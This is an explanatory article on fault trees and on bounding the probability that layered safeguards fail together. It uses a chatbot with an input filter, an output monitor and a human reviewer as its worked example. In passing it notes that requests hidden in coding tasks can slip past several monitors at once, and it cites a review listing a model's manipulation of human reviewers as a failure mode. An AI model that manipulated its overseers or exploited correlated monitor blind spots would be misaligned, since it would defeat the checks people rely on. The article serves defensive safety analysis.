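# Estimating and bounding the probability that several safeguards fail together, in fault trees and AI safety cases

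## What is a joint failure probability, and why is it usually a product?

A joint failure probability is the probability that several specified failures all occur on the same occasion. Engineers need one when a system has layers of protection, because harm then requires every layer to fail at once. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of a site with two diesel generators and a battery, which loses all its direct-current power only when all three are out of action together. AI developers rely on the same reasoning when they screen requests, check answers and use a person as the final safeguard. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a brief for Bloomberg, that the company meant to contain the risks of its new models with a "layered safety stack".

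Analysts usually estimate the probability that several safeguards all fail by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. This works if the failures are independent. If they tend to happen together, the product is too low, sometimes by a large factor.

Most such products come from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers first used the method in 1961 on a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still called the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 handbook the leading technical source on how to do fault tree analysis. NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the 1986 Challenger accident because an early calculation had given such a low probability of mission success.

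### A fault tree for an AI service

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with three safeguards against dangerous requests. An input filter blocks requests it classes as harmful, and an output monitor blocks draft answers it classes as harmful. On sensitive subjects, a human reviewer is also supposed to approve the answer before it goes out. To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with a top event, the system failure whose probability they want to estimate, and works down to its causes. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each is per harmful request.

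- **Top event: a harmful answer reaches the user** (AND gate)
  - F: the filter lets the request through (0.05)
  - M: the monitor passes the answer (0.05)
  - Review fails (OR gate)
    - R1: the reviewer reads the answer and approves it (0.04)
    - R2: the answer goes out unread because the queue is too long (0.01)

F, M, R1 and R2 are basic events, failures at the bottom of the tree that the analyst does not break down further. An AND gate fails when all its inputs fail, and an OR gate fails when at least one does. The split under the reviewer reflects a concern raised in a published review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the developer relied on human oversight without specifying how it would operate, and lists predictable ways a reviewer can fail: automation bias (trusting the machine's verdict), alert fatigue, time pressure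 and manipulation by the model's outputs. It adds that a model may produce more output than people can read.

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one were removed. This tree has two, {F, M, R1} and {F, M, R2}. All three events in a set must occur for that set to let the harmful answer out.

To put a number on the tree, the analyst needs a rule for each gate. Write P(B|A) for the probability of B given that A has occurred. For any two failures A and B,

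P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Both rules hold whatever the relation between A and B. If P(B|A) equals P(B), the failures are independent, and the rules shrink to the ones that most analysts use:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

In the example, review fails with probability 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.0496, and the top event has probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0496 = 0.000124, or about one harmful request in 8,000. A quicker method is to multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add the products, which gives 0.0001 + 0.000025 = 0.000125. Vesely and colleagues call this the rare-event approximation and put its error at no more than about ten per cent when each probability is below 0.1. The approximation is cautious because it slightly overestimates the chance of failure.

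Vesely and colleagues also warn that a fault tree is a qualitative model, which analysts can choose to quantify, and that it covers only the faults the analyst finds credible. The tree above, for example, omits the possibility that a thief copies the model and runs it without safeguards.

### From the tree to the safety case

A figure like one in 8,000 is usually one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings followed, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

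For the chatbot, the main claim might be that the service is acceptably safe for public use. A narrower claim would support it, for example that fewer than one harmful request in 5,000 ends in a harmful answer. The fault tree supports that narrower claim, and test results for the filter, the monitor and the reviewers support the figures in the tree. It is easy to leave out the further claim that the three fail independently, because multiplying their failure probabilities already assumes it. That claim needs evidence as much as the others do, and tests of each safeguard on its own cannot provide it.

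People disagree about how closely fault trees and safety cases should be connected. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that safety cases are not meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, so explicit risk models should inform them and never be replaced by them. Feakins and colleagues follow the older engineering tradition, in which risk assessment underpins the safety case from the start, and they complain that AI safety cases have drifted away from it. In practice, both positions require much the same thing, a worked-out risk model to support the safety case's argument.

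Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a set of conference slides, pairs fault trees with what the firm calls a live safety case. Engineers attach a measured indicator to each claim and treat the claim as potentially invalid if the indicator crosses its threshold. This is sensible, but indicators that track each safeguard separately won't detect a rise in joint failures if the individual failure rates stay the same. For example, the filter and the monitor could each keep missing exactly 5 per cent of harmful requests while the share that both miss increased severalfold.

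### Independence and positive dependence

If F and M are independent, learning that the filter has just let a harmful request through does not change the estimated probability that the monitor fails, which stays at 0.05. If learning this should raise the estimate, so that P(M|F) is greater than P(M), the two failures are positively dependent.

When one safeguard on a service fails, the others are often more likely to fail too. A request in an obscure dialect, or one that hides its purpose inside an innocent-looking coding task, may be hard for both a filter and a monitor to catch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that layered checks may share things such as a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption, and concludes that the number of checks "alone provides little assurance". Neither failure has to cause the other, and learning that either safeguard failed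 raises the probability that the other did by the same factor.

Dependence can also make the joint probability smaller than the product. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with two cards drawn from a pack without replacement. The chance of at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of at least one king is the same, so the product is 0.022. The actual chance of getting both is 0.012, because an ace uses up one of the two draws. Similarly, if a monitor were trained specifically on the filter's misses, the product might overstate the chance that both fail, but this would need to be shown.

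### Why analysts multiply anyway

One reason for using the product is that it needs only one number for each basic event, while a complete description of how *n* failures combine needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 7 for three failures and 1,023 for ten. The slides from Edge Case Research give the product as the AND-gate formula without stating any conditions.

The data are often missing as well, because different teams or vendors build the safeguards, test them on different material and keep different records. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, describes this as the common case for AI systems assembled in stages, where an operator may have only a log of passes and failures and no shared test set. Even with a shared set, two safeguards that each miss one request in twenty would, if independent, both miss the same request only once in 400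 requests, so anyone estimating P(M|F) must first collect many failures of F. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, and they count the difficulty of modelling it among the main obstacles, along with a shortage of historical data.

The third reason for multiplying is a convention, and it is better justified than the other two. In a well-made fault tree, the gates and event definitions are supposed to represent all the dependence between events. The handbook tells analysts to write any dependence that affects the system's logic into the events themselves, so that the second input to an AND gate becomes "B, given that A has occurred". If an overloaded server would disable both the filter and the monitor, the analyst should draw the overload as a separate event. The basic events at the bottom of the tree are then independent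 by construction, so multiplying their probabilities is correct. Jahanian similarly derives the product for a minimal cut set from the premise that its basic events are independent.

The convention assumes a finished tree, but nobody can tell from the drawing whether the tree is finished. Analysts can include the server because they know about it. They are much less likely to include "requests that happen to be hard for any language model", which has no part number or maintenance record. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) lists among the method's limitations that basic events are not always independent. In one branch of its example tree for a sealed container, a metal seal, a plug and at least two of three compression seals must all fail. Each component fails with probability one in a thousand, so the product for that branch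 is about three in a trillion. No test could check such a figure directly, and it rests almost entirely on the independence assumption.

### Opposite effects at the two gates

Positive dependence does not make every number in a fault tree worse. Li illustrates this with two failures of probability 0.05 each, using the failure correlation measured in a system that first classifies network traffic and then names the type of attack. This correlation is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide, and it averaged 0.298 in that system. Li did not test a pair of redundant safeguards, so for the chatbot the figures are an illustration of the arithmetic, not a forecast.

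With that correlation the joint probability is 0.0167, where independence would give 0.0025. Applied to the filter and the monitor, and counted over 10,000 harmful requests, the two cases look like this:

| Outcome | Independent | Joint probability 0.0167 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 25 | 167 |
| Only the filter fails | 475 | 333 |
| Only the monitor fails | 475 | 333 |
| Neither fails | 9,025 | 9,167 |
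| At least one fails | 975 | 833 |

Each safeguard misses 500 requests in both columns, but the misses overlap more, so joint failures become 6.7 times as common. The probability of at least one failure falls from 0.0975 to 0.0833, about 15 per cent. The conditional probability P(M|F) rises from one in twenty to one in three, so once a request has passed the filter, the monitor gives far less protection than its test score suggests.

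The OR-gate rule explains why the two results move in opposite directions. The separate probabilities add up to 0.10 whether or not the failures are dependent, so any probability that dependence adds to "both" must come off "at least one". Here that amount is about 0.014, which is a modest correction to 0.0975 but more than five times 0.0025. If the monitor misses exactly what the filter misses, "at least one" drops by roughly half, to 0.05, and "both" rises twentyfold, also to 0.05. This is the highest value that the Fréchet bounds (the limits that the separate probabilities place on the joint one) allow for "both".

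Assuming that failures are independent when they are positively dependent overestimates the risk at an OR gate, which errs on the side of caution, but underestimates it at an AND gate. The error does the most damage at AND gates because they represent layered protection, where the case for a second safeguard is that two small probabilities multiply into a much smaller one.

A single AND gate can account for most of a fault tree's top-event probability. Jahanian analyses an industrial safety function with seven basic events and seven minimal cut sets, and gets a top-event probability of 0.000045. About 95 per cent of that comes from one cut set, the failure of two identical valves, whose probability is 0.00655 multiplied by itself. If one valve being stuck raised the chance that the other was stuck to one in ten, which is plausible for two valves of the same make, the probability for the pair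 would be about fifteen times higher, and the rest of the tree would contribute very little to the total.

Each further layer adds another conditional probability to the chain. For the chatbot, the exact expression is P(F) × P(M|F) × P(review fails | F and M). If each of the last two factors is one in three, the probability of the top event is 0.0056, or about one harmful request in 180, compared with the one in 8,000 obtained by multiplying the unconditional probabilities.

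With three failures, even knowing the probability that each pair fails together doesn't determine the probability that all three do. Li constructs two cases in which every failure has probability 0.5 and every pair fails together with probability 0.27, a little above the 0.25 that independence would give. All three fail together with probability 0.04 in one case and 0.27 in the other. If the failures were independent, that probability would be 0.125. An analyst with exact probabilities for every pair of safeguards in such a case still could not tell whether the product for all three was too low or too high.

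## What can be said when the dependence is unknown?

An analyst who knows how often each safeguard fails, but not how the failures overlap, can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the joint failure probability, called the Fréchet bounds. Platz (1982), in *Bounds for the probability of a union*, a survey for a Nordic reactor safety project, reports that George Boole derived such limits in 1854 and that Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten them without further information. Ferson and Sentz, in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, credit Boole with seeing what follows from assuming nothing about dependence, though they note that critics often call his treatment cavalier or even wrong.

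### Two failures

Two failures cannot coincide more often than the rarer one occurs, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). The lower limit comes from the OR-gate rule, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and it cannot be negative either. Together these give

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

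Putting both limits back into the OR-gate rule gives

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, represents each failure as a strip on a line of length 1 to show which arrangement of outcomes reaches each limit. Suppose A fails on 100 requests in 1,000 and B fails on 50. If all of B's failures fall inside A's, both fail on 50 requests and at least one fails on 100, which are the upper limit for AND and the lower limit for OR. If the strips don't overlap, A and B never fail together and at least one fails on 150 requests, which are the lower limit for AND and the upper limit for OR. Partial overlaps give the values in between. The strips have to overlap only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

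Partial knowledge about dependence cuts the range down. Ferson and Sentz define the gates under eight different assumptions about dependence, most of which are easy to work out for these two failures:

| What the analyst knows | P(A and B) | P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0 to 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.15 |
| The failures are independent | 0.005 | 0.145 |
| They overlap as much as possible | 0.05 | 0.1 |
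| They never coincide | 0 | 0.15 |
| They are positively dependent | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.145 |
| They are negatively dependent | 0 to 0.005 | 0.145 to 0.15 |

Safeguards that tend to fail on the same requests belong in the row for positive dependence, where the lowest possible joint probability is the product of the individual failure probabilities. An analyst who is sure of positive dependence and still reports the product, 0.005, is therefore reporting the best case. Knowing the direction of the dependence does not lower the upper limit, which stays at 0.05.

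### Any number of failures

For *n* failures with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the OR bounds keep the same form:

max(P₁, ..., Pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, P₁ + ... + Pₙ)

Mathematicians call the upper limit the union bound, and some safety cases reuse it in the sum of doubts, a rule for adding up the doubts in supporting claims. Platz gets the AND bounds from the OR bounds by looking at successes. "All fail" is the opposite of "at least one works", and each safeguard works with probability 1 − Pᵢ. The probability that at least one works is no more than the sum of these, *n* − (P₁ + ... + Pₙ), and no less than the largest of them. Subtracting both from 1 gives

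max(0, P₁ + ... + Pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(P₁, ..., Pₙ)

Consider three layers of protection with failure probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

| Outcome | Lowest | Independence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| At least two fail | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.06 |
| At least one fails | 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.16 |

The probability that all three layers fail is at most 200 times the product of their individual failure probabilities. It reaches this bound if the failures are nested, so that the strongest layer fails only on requests that also defeat the other two. In 20,000 requests, that would mean 200 joint failures, where independence predicts one. At the OR gate, by contrast, assuming independence gives a probability only 4 per cent below the worst case.

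The middle row comes from Salako's formula for at least *k* failures out of *n*. In the worst case, the 0.05 failure and the 0.01 failure each occur only with the 0.1 failure and never with each other, so the probability that at least two safeguards fail is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. This matters for voting systems in which harm requires two of three safeguards to fail.

Adding a safeguard lowers the AND upper bound only if the new safeguard is less likely to fail than each of the others. A fourth layer with failure probability 0.05 would cut the product from 0.00005 to 0.0000025 but leave the upper bound at 0.01. When nothing is known about dependence, an analyst can claim only that a stack of safeguards is at least as good as its best member. For the chatbot in the earlier example, this means that up to about one harmful request in 20 could get through, compared with one in 8,000 if the safeguards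 failed independently.

### What pairwise data adds

A shared test set often lets an analyst measure how frequently each pair of safeguards fails together, even if triple failures are too rare to count. Suppose three safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, and each pair fails together with probability 0.02, twice what independence would give. If all three fail together with probability *t*, then each pair fails without the third with probability 0.02 − *t*, so *t* cannot exceed 0.02. Each safeguard fails alone with probability 0.1 − 2 × (0.02 − *t*) − *t*, or 0.06 + *t*, which is positive even if *t* is zero. The probability that all three fail together can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

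Without the pairwise data, *t* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The data cuts the upper bound by a factor of five, to 0.02, but that is still 20 times the 0.001 that independence would give. If *t* is 0.02, the third safeguard fails whenever the other two do, and if *t* is 0, all three never fail together. The probability of at least one failure is 0.24 + *t*, so it lies between 0.24 and 0.26, compared with between 0.1 and 0.3 without the pairwise data.

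If every pair failed together with probability 0.01, as independence predicts, then by the same reasoning the probability of all three failing together could be as high as 0.01. So a developer whose pairwise tests show no sign of dependence could still underestimate the probability of a triple failure by a factor of ten.

The probability that every layer in a stack fails together cannot exceed the probability that any given pair of them fails together. In the three-layer example, if a test showed that the two strongest layers fail together with probability 0.002, the upper bound for all three would fall from 0.01 to 0.002.

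For an OR gate with many inputs, the best-known pairwise limits are the Bonferroni bounds:

sum of single probabilities − sum of all pair probabilities ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ sum of single probabilities

The upper limit here does not use the pair probabilities. To improve it, Platz splits "at least one fails" into pieces that cannot overlap: the first failure occurs, or the second occurs without the first, or the third occurs without either of those, and so on. The third piece, for instance, is at most the probability that the third failure occurs without the first, which is P₃ − P(1 and 3). By applying this to every piece, the analyst can subtract one pair probability for each failure after the first, and choosing pairs with larger probabilities gives a tighter bound.

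The named bounds differ in which pairs they use. Kounias used pairs that all share one failure. Vanmarcke and Ditlevsen, working on structural reliability, took each failure's largest overlap with any earlier one in the list, so their result depends on the list's order. Hunter proved in 1976 that the permitted sets of pairs are exactly those that link all the failures into a network without loops, called a spanning tree. The analyst can easily find the best set by starting from any failure and repeatedly adding the unconnected failure that has the largest overlap with one already in the network. Worsley published the bound independently in 1982, so it is usually called the Hunter–Worsley bound.

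Platz tried all of these on ten overlapping events whose separate probabilities add up to 1.41, so the union bound gives only the trivial upper limit of 1. The other upper bounds were 0.969 (Vanmarcke–Ditlevsen), 0.948 (Kounias) and 0.918 (Hunter). The Bonferroni lower limit was only 0.068, which is worse than the 0.3 available without any pairwise data, since one of the events has that probability by itself. Applying the same Bonferroni formula to only four well-chosen events raised the lower limit to 0.578.

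In a fault tree, analysts apply these bounds to the minimal cut sets, because the top event occurs when at least one cut set does. Platz's example has ten cut sets built from independent basic events, each with probability 0.1. The exact top-event probability is 0.0580. The plain sum gives 0.0631, and Hunter's bound gives 0.0605, which halves the error. The cut sets in this tree depend on each other only because they share basic events. If the basic events were dependent, the analyst would need measured or assumed probabilities for the cut sets and their overlaps before using these formulas.

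In *A nested hierarchy of second order upper bounds on system failure probability*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2023) argue that pairwise bounds are useful in practice because an exact answer requires knowing the dependence of every order among the cut sets, and dependence beyond pairs is generally difficult to obtain. This is a good argument for the OR gate at the top of a tree, but a weaker one for the AND gates beneath it, where a pairwise test can leave the probability uncertain by a factor of 20.

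Hunter's bound is not always the tightest that the pairwise data permits. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives a counterexample with general pair probabilities and a proof that the bound is exact when every pair is independent. For four pairwise independent events with probabilities 0.35, 0.2, 0.19 and 0.13, the bound is 0.688, while full independence would give 0.634. Pairwise independence therefore isn't enough to justify multiplying probabilities at an OR gate either.

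### Repeated events

The simplest way to bound a whole fault tree is to apply the Fréchet bounds at each gate in turn, working up from the basic events. Each gate's output range covers every possible dependence between its inputs, so it contains the true probability whenever the input ranges do.

Bounds calculated gate by gate can be much too wide when a basic event appears more than once in the tree. Suppose a system fails if (A and B) or (A and C) occurs, where A has a probability of 0.01 and B and C each have a probability of 0.05. A might be the failure of a logging service that both a monitor and an audit depend on. "A and B" has a probability of at most 0.01, and so does "A and C", so adding these bounds at the OR gate gives an upper bound of 0.02. But the system cannot fail unless A occurs, so the true maximum is 0.01.

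The error arises because each gate's worst case is possible separately, but the worst cases cannot all hold at once. "A and B" reaches 0.01 only if B occurs every time A does, and "A and C" reaches 0.01 only if C also occurs every time A does. Both combinations then occur on exactly the same occasions, but the OR gate reaches 0.02 only if they never occur together.

If each basic event appears only once in the tree, the gate-by-gate bound is sharp, meaning that some dependence between the events produces exactly that value. The branches have no events in common, so the analyst can choose the worst dependence within each branch and still choose any dependence between branches. It is therefore worth rewriting the tree to remove repeated events. For example, "(A and B) or (A and C)" is equivalent to "A and (B or C)", and the bound for the second version is the smaller of 0.01 and 0.1, which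 is 0.01.

Some fault trees cannot be written with AND and OR gates so that each safeguard appears only once. One example is a tree in which harm requires at least two of three safeguards to fail, so that the cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. If each safeguard fails with probability 0.1, the gate-by-gate bound is 0.3, but Salako's formula gives 0.15. In the worst case, failures always occur exactly two at a time, and because the three probabilities sum to 0.3, this can happen on 15 per cent of occasions. If the safeguards failed independently, the probability of harm would be 0.028.

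### A linear program for the whole tree

Hailperin showed in 1965 how to find the sharp bounds for any combination of events. His method considers every possible outcome of the whole system, where an outcome specifies which basic events occur and which do not. Three events have eight outcomes. Write x₁₁₀ for the probability that A and B occur but C does not, x₁₀₁ for A and C without B, and so on. These eight numbers are unknown, but they must meet the following requirements:

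- None of them is negative, and together they add up to 1.
- For A: x₁₀₀ + x₁₁₀ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₁₁ = 0.01
- For B: x₀₁₀ + x₁₁₀ + x₀₁₁ + x₁₁₁ = 0.05
- For C: x₀₀₁ + x₁₀₁ + x₀₁₁ + x₁₁₁ = 0.05

For the tree above, the top event occurs in three of the eight outcomes, so its probability is x₁₁₀ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₁₁. The sharp upper and lower bounds are the largest and smallest values this sum can take while meeting the requirements. The sum and the requirements are all linear in the unknown probabilities, so finding each bound is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves routinely.

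This problem is small enough to solve by hand. All three terms also appear in the line for A, so they cannot add up to more than 0.01. Setting x₁₁₀ to 0.01, x₀₁₀ to 0.04, x₀₀₁ to 0.05, x₀₀₀ to 0.90 and the rest to zero meets every requirement and gives a total of exactly 0.01, which is therefore the upper bound. The lower bound is 0, because A can occur on its own.

An analyst can add further evidence as extra lines. If shared tests showed that A and B fail together with probability at most 0.002, and likewise A and C, the upper bound would fall to 0.004. Salako confirms that the approach works for exact values or ranges, and for any logical combination of the events. *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents a function that runs Hailperin's method and also accepts conditional probabilities, so an analyst could enter a measured value of P(M|F) directly.

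The program is hard to solve for large trees because it needs 2ⁿ unknowns for n basic events, which is 128 for seven events, about a million for 20 and about a trillion for 40. A small textbook tree such as the pressure tank is manageable, but an industrial tree may have hundreds of basic events.

A cleverer formulation is unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. In *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) proved that finding either end of the sharp range for the probability that at least one event occurs is NP-hard, even when the only inputs are single and pairwise probabilities. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Earlier researchers had shown that even checking whether a list of such probabilities is consistent is NP-hard. The probabilities are certain to be consistent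 if they all come from one set of test results, but not if they come from separate experiments or from experts. For example, an expert could say that A occurs whenever B does and B occurs whenever C does, but that A and C never occur together.

Analysts can often avoid the worst case. Plain AND gates, OR gates and voting gates have quick formulas. Any branch that shares no events with the rest of the tree can be solved separately and then treated as a single event with a range of probabilities. If repeated events still make the linear program too large, analysts can use the gate-by-gate bound, which is conservative.

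### Are the bounds too wide to guide a decision?

One objection is that a range from 0 to 0.01 is of very little use to a decision-maker, because it covers everything from three layers that never fail together to two layers that add no protection beyond the third.

For a safety claim, though, only the upper bound matters. Ghosh and Bhattacharya point out that an upper bound is conservative by definition and so can support decisions about reliability. If the three layers need to keep harm below one request in 50, the bound of one in 100 is enough to show that they do, without any argument about independence.

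If the bound misses the target, it shows how much the claim relies on evidence about dependence. The chatbot's safety case claimed that fewer than one harmful request in 5,000 ends in a harmful answer, a probability of 0.0002. Since the filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, the monitor and the reviewers can both fail on at most 0.4 per cent of the requests it misses. Under independence they would both fail on about 0.25 per cent, so the claim holds only if dependence raises their joint failure rate by less than about 60 per cent. The correlation that Li measured would make joint failures of the filter and monitor alone 6.7 times as common as under independence. A developer can test the 0.4 per cent requirement directly by collecting harmful requests that get past the filter and running them through the other two safeguards.

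An analyst can also leave the dependence open only where it is unknown. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies a linear program of this kind to a decision about how many animals to test before admitting an imported herd. In one scenario, Iskandar treated the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak as independent, fixed the correlation between the test's two error properties at −0.85, and left open only the dependence between the first pair of quantities and the second. Analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of plausible outcomes. The size of this effect does not carry over to fault trees, because the dependences were between uncertain inputs to a cost model rather than between failures. But the narrower ranges came from additional assumptions, and a decision-maker who prefers those ranges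 needs some reason to believe the assumptions.

The objection is much stronger when the decision is whether to add a safeguard. The AND bound depends only on the strongest layer, so a developer who relied on it alone would never add a second monitor unless it was better than everything already installed. That would be a mistake, because two imperfect monitors seldom miss exactly the same requests. To estimate how much the second monitor helps, the analyst needs some account of why the two would fail together.

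## How are shared causes built into a fault tree?

Engineers usually handle dependence by looking for its cause and adding that cause to the fault tree. A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail from one shared cause, such as a flood or an error in a maintenance manual. If analysts can name the cause, they add it as a basic event. When the causes are too many or too obscure to list, they use past failures to estimate how often one cause disables several components, and add a single event to represent all of those causes.

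### One base model under two safeguards

Suppose the company built both the chatbot's filter and its monitor by fine-tuning the same base model. Suppose also that this model misreads one harmful request in 100 in a way that gets it past both safeguards (the figures are again invented). The original tree treats the two as separate:

- **Filter and monitor both miss the request** (AND gate)
  - F: the filter misses it (0.05)
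  - M: the monitor misses it (0.05)

With the shared cause added, the tree becomes:

- **Filter and monitor both miss the request** (AND gate)
  - The filter misses it (OR gate)
    - S: the base model misreads the request (0.01)
    - F′: the filter misses it for some other reason (0.0404)
  - The monitor misses it (OR gate)
    - S: the base model misreads the request (0.01)
    - M′: the monitor misses it for some other reason (0.0404)

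Each safeguard still misses 5 per cent of harmful requests.

S appears twice in the new tree, and an analyst who simply multiplied the two branches would get 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 again. To avoid this, the analyst first removes the repetition. "(S or F′) and (S or M′)" is equivalent to "S or (F′ and M′)", so

P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 0.0116

This is 4.6 times the product. The minimal cut sets of the full tree change too. Before, a harmful answer needed three failures, {F, M, R1} or {F, M, R2}. Now {S, R1} and {S, R2} are enough, so when a request is misread, only the human reviewer can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. If the reviewer still fails independently, about one harmful request in 1,700 gets an answer, whereas the safety case claimed fewer than one in 5,000. Each safeguard misses 500 of every 10,000 harmful requests, and the claim would hold only if the base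 model caused no more than about 17 of those misses.

### The beta-factor model

Two pumps of the same make may share dozens of possible causes of failure, each too rare to estimate. The beta-factor model replaces them all with one number. Let Q be the probability that a given component fails, and let β be the fraction of Q that comes from causes that disable every component in the group. A shared cause then occurs with probability βQ, and each component fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)Q. Two redundant components both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons, so

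P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The formula leaves out the overlap between the two terms, which is negligible when Q is small. If Q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the shared causes contribute 0.0001 and the separate causes contribute 0.0009², or 0.00000081. The components therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

A third component changes the second term from a square to a cube but leaves βQ as it was:

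| Redundant components | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0001008 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.0001000 |

If the components fail independently, adding the third makes the system a thousand times less likely to fail, but with a β of 0.1 it reduces the probability of failure by less than 1 per cent. Reducing β would help much more, and the engineer could do this, for instance, by buying the second component from another manufacturer. Halving β to 0.05 would nearly halve the probability that the original two components fail together.

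Setting β to 0 gives the product, and setting it to 1 gives the upper Fréchet bound, so one parameter covers the whole range of positive dependence. For rare failures, β is almost equal to the failure correlation. In the chatbot example, S accounts for one-fifth of each safeguard's misses, so β is 0.2.

The model is crude for groups of three or more because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. A badly fitted seal, for example, might affect only two pumps out of three.

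### Alpha factors and multiple Greek letters

The alpha-factor model accounts for partial failures by counting how many components fail in each event. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define αₖ as the number of failure events in which exactly *k* components of a group failed from the same cause, divided by the total number of failure events in such groups. αₖ is therefore the probability that a failure, once it happens, involves exactly *k* components.

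In an invented record of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, one pump failed in 90 events, two failed in 7, and all three failed in 3. The alpha factors are therefore 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

The multiple Greek letter model gives the probability that the cause of one pump's failure also made other pumps fail. The 100 events contain 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 pump failures. Of these, 23 occurred in events where at least two pumps failed, including 9 in events where all three failed.

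| Parameter | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Share of failure events that involve one pump | 0.90 |
| α₂ | Share that involve exactly two pumps | 0.07 |
| α₃ | Share that involve all three | 0.03 |
| β | Probability that the cause of one pump's failure also disabled at least one other | 23/113 = 0.20 |
| γ | Probability that it disabled the third as well, if it disabled a second | 9/23 = 0.39 |

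Larger groups need further letters, starting with δ for a fourth component. The two models contain the same information, and analysts can convert one into the other. Alpha factors are easier to estimate because analysts can calculate them directly from event counts.

If each pump fails with probability 0.001, and every demand calls on all three pumps, a shared cause disables all three with probability β × γ × 0.001, or 0.00008. The beta-factor model, with the same β of 0.20, would give 0.0002, about two and a half times too high. But for a system that needs two working pumps out of three, the beta-factor model's estimate is too low. It gives a probability of 0.00021 for losing at least two pumps, compared with 0.00027 based on the record, because it cannot represent the seven events in which exactly two pumps failed.

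### How nuclear event records supply the numbers

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, staff find these events by searching the reports that plants file with the NRC and two industry collections of equipment failures. They use the most recent 15 years of data and publish the results as both alpha factors and multiple Greek letters.

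Joint failures of any one type of component are rare, so the analysts start with a prior, a distribution based on a wider class of equipment, and update it with that component's events. The choice of class can change the prior substantially. Ma and colleagues report that the average prior values for strainers (which keep debris out of cooling water) are two to three times higher than the generic values, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent lower. They now recommend a separate prior for each type of component.

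Alpha factors also vary by cause. The nuclear industry objected that when inspectors already know why a component failed, they should not count joint failures that came from other causes. The NRC responded with causal alpha factors, which are alpha factors calculated separately for failures due to the component itself, its design, its environment, human action and everything else. For motor-driven pumps, α₂ is 0.0107 over all causes but 0.0347 for environmental ones, so a failure with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris, is about three times as likely as the average failure to involve exactly two pumps. But splitting the data by cause leaves fewer events for each one, so the analysts have to pool dissimilar components to get enough.

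Common-cause events are becoming rarer even in the combined database, which has 164 for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, a tenfold fall in the yearly rate. As Ma and colleagues observe, the estimates will become harder to make with fewer events, and engineers may need a new method.

### Simulating the cause instead

Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, think the conventional treatment has deeper problems than a shortage of events. Analysts may disagree about how to classify an event, and the resulting parameters do not separate physical causes from poor maintenance or organisational ones. The parameters also describe an average plant, change slowly when a real plant replaces its equipment, and are of very little use for a new reactor design with no operating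 history. Bui and colleagues instead propose simulation-informed dependency analysis, which models how components wear out and how people maintain them, then counts how often the simulated components fail together.

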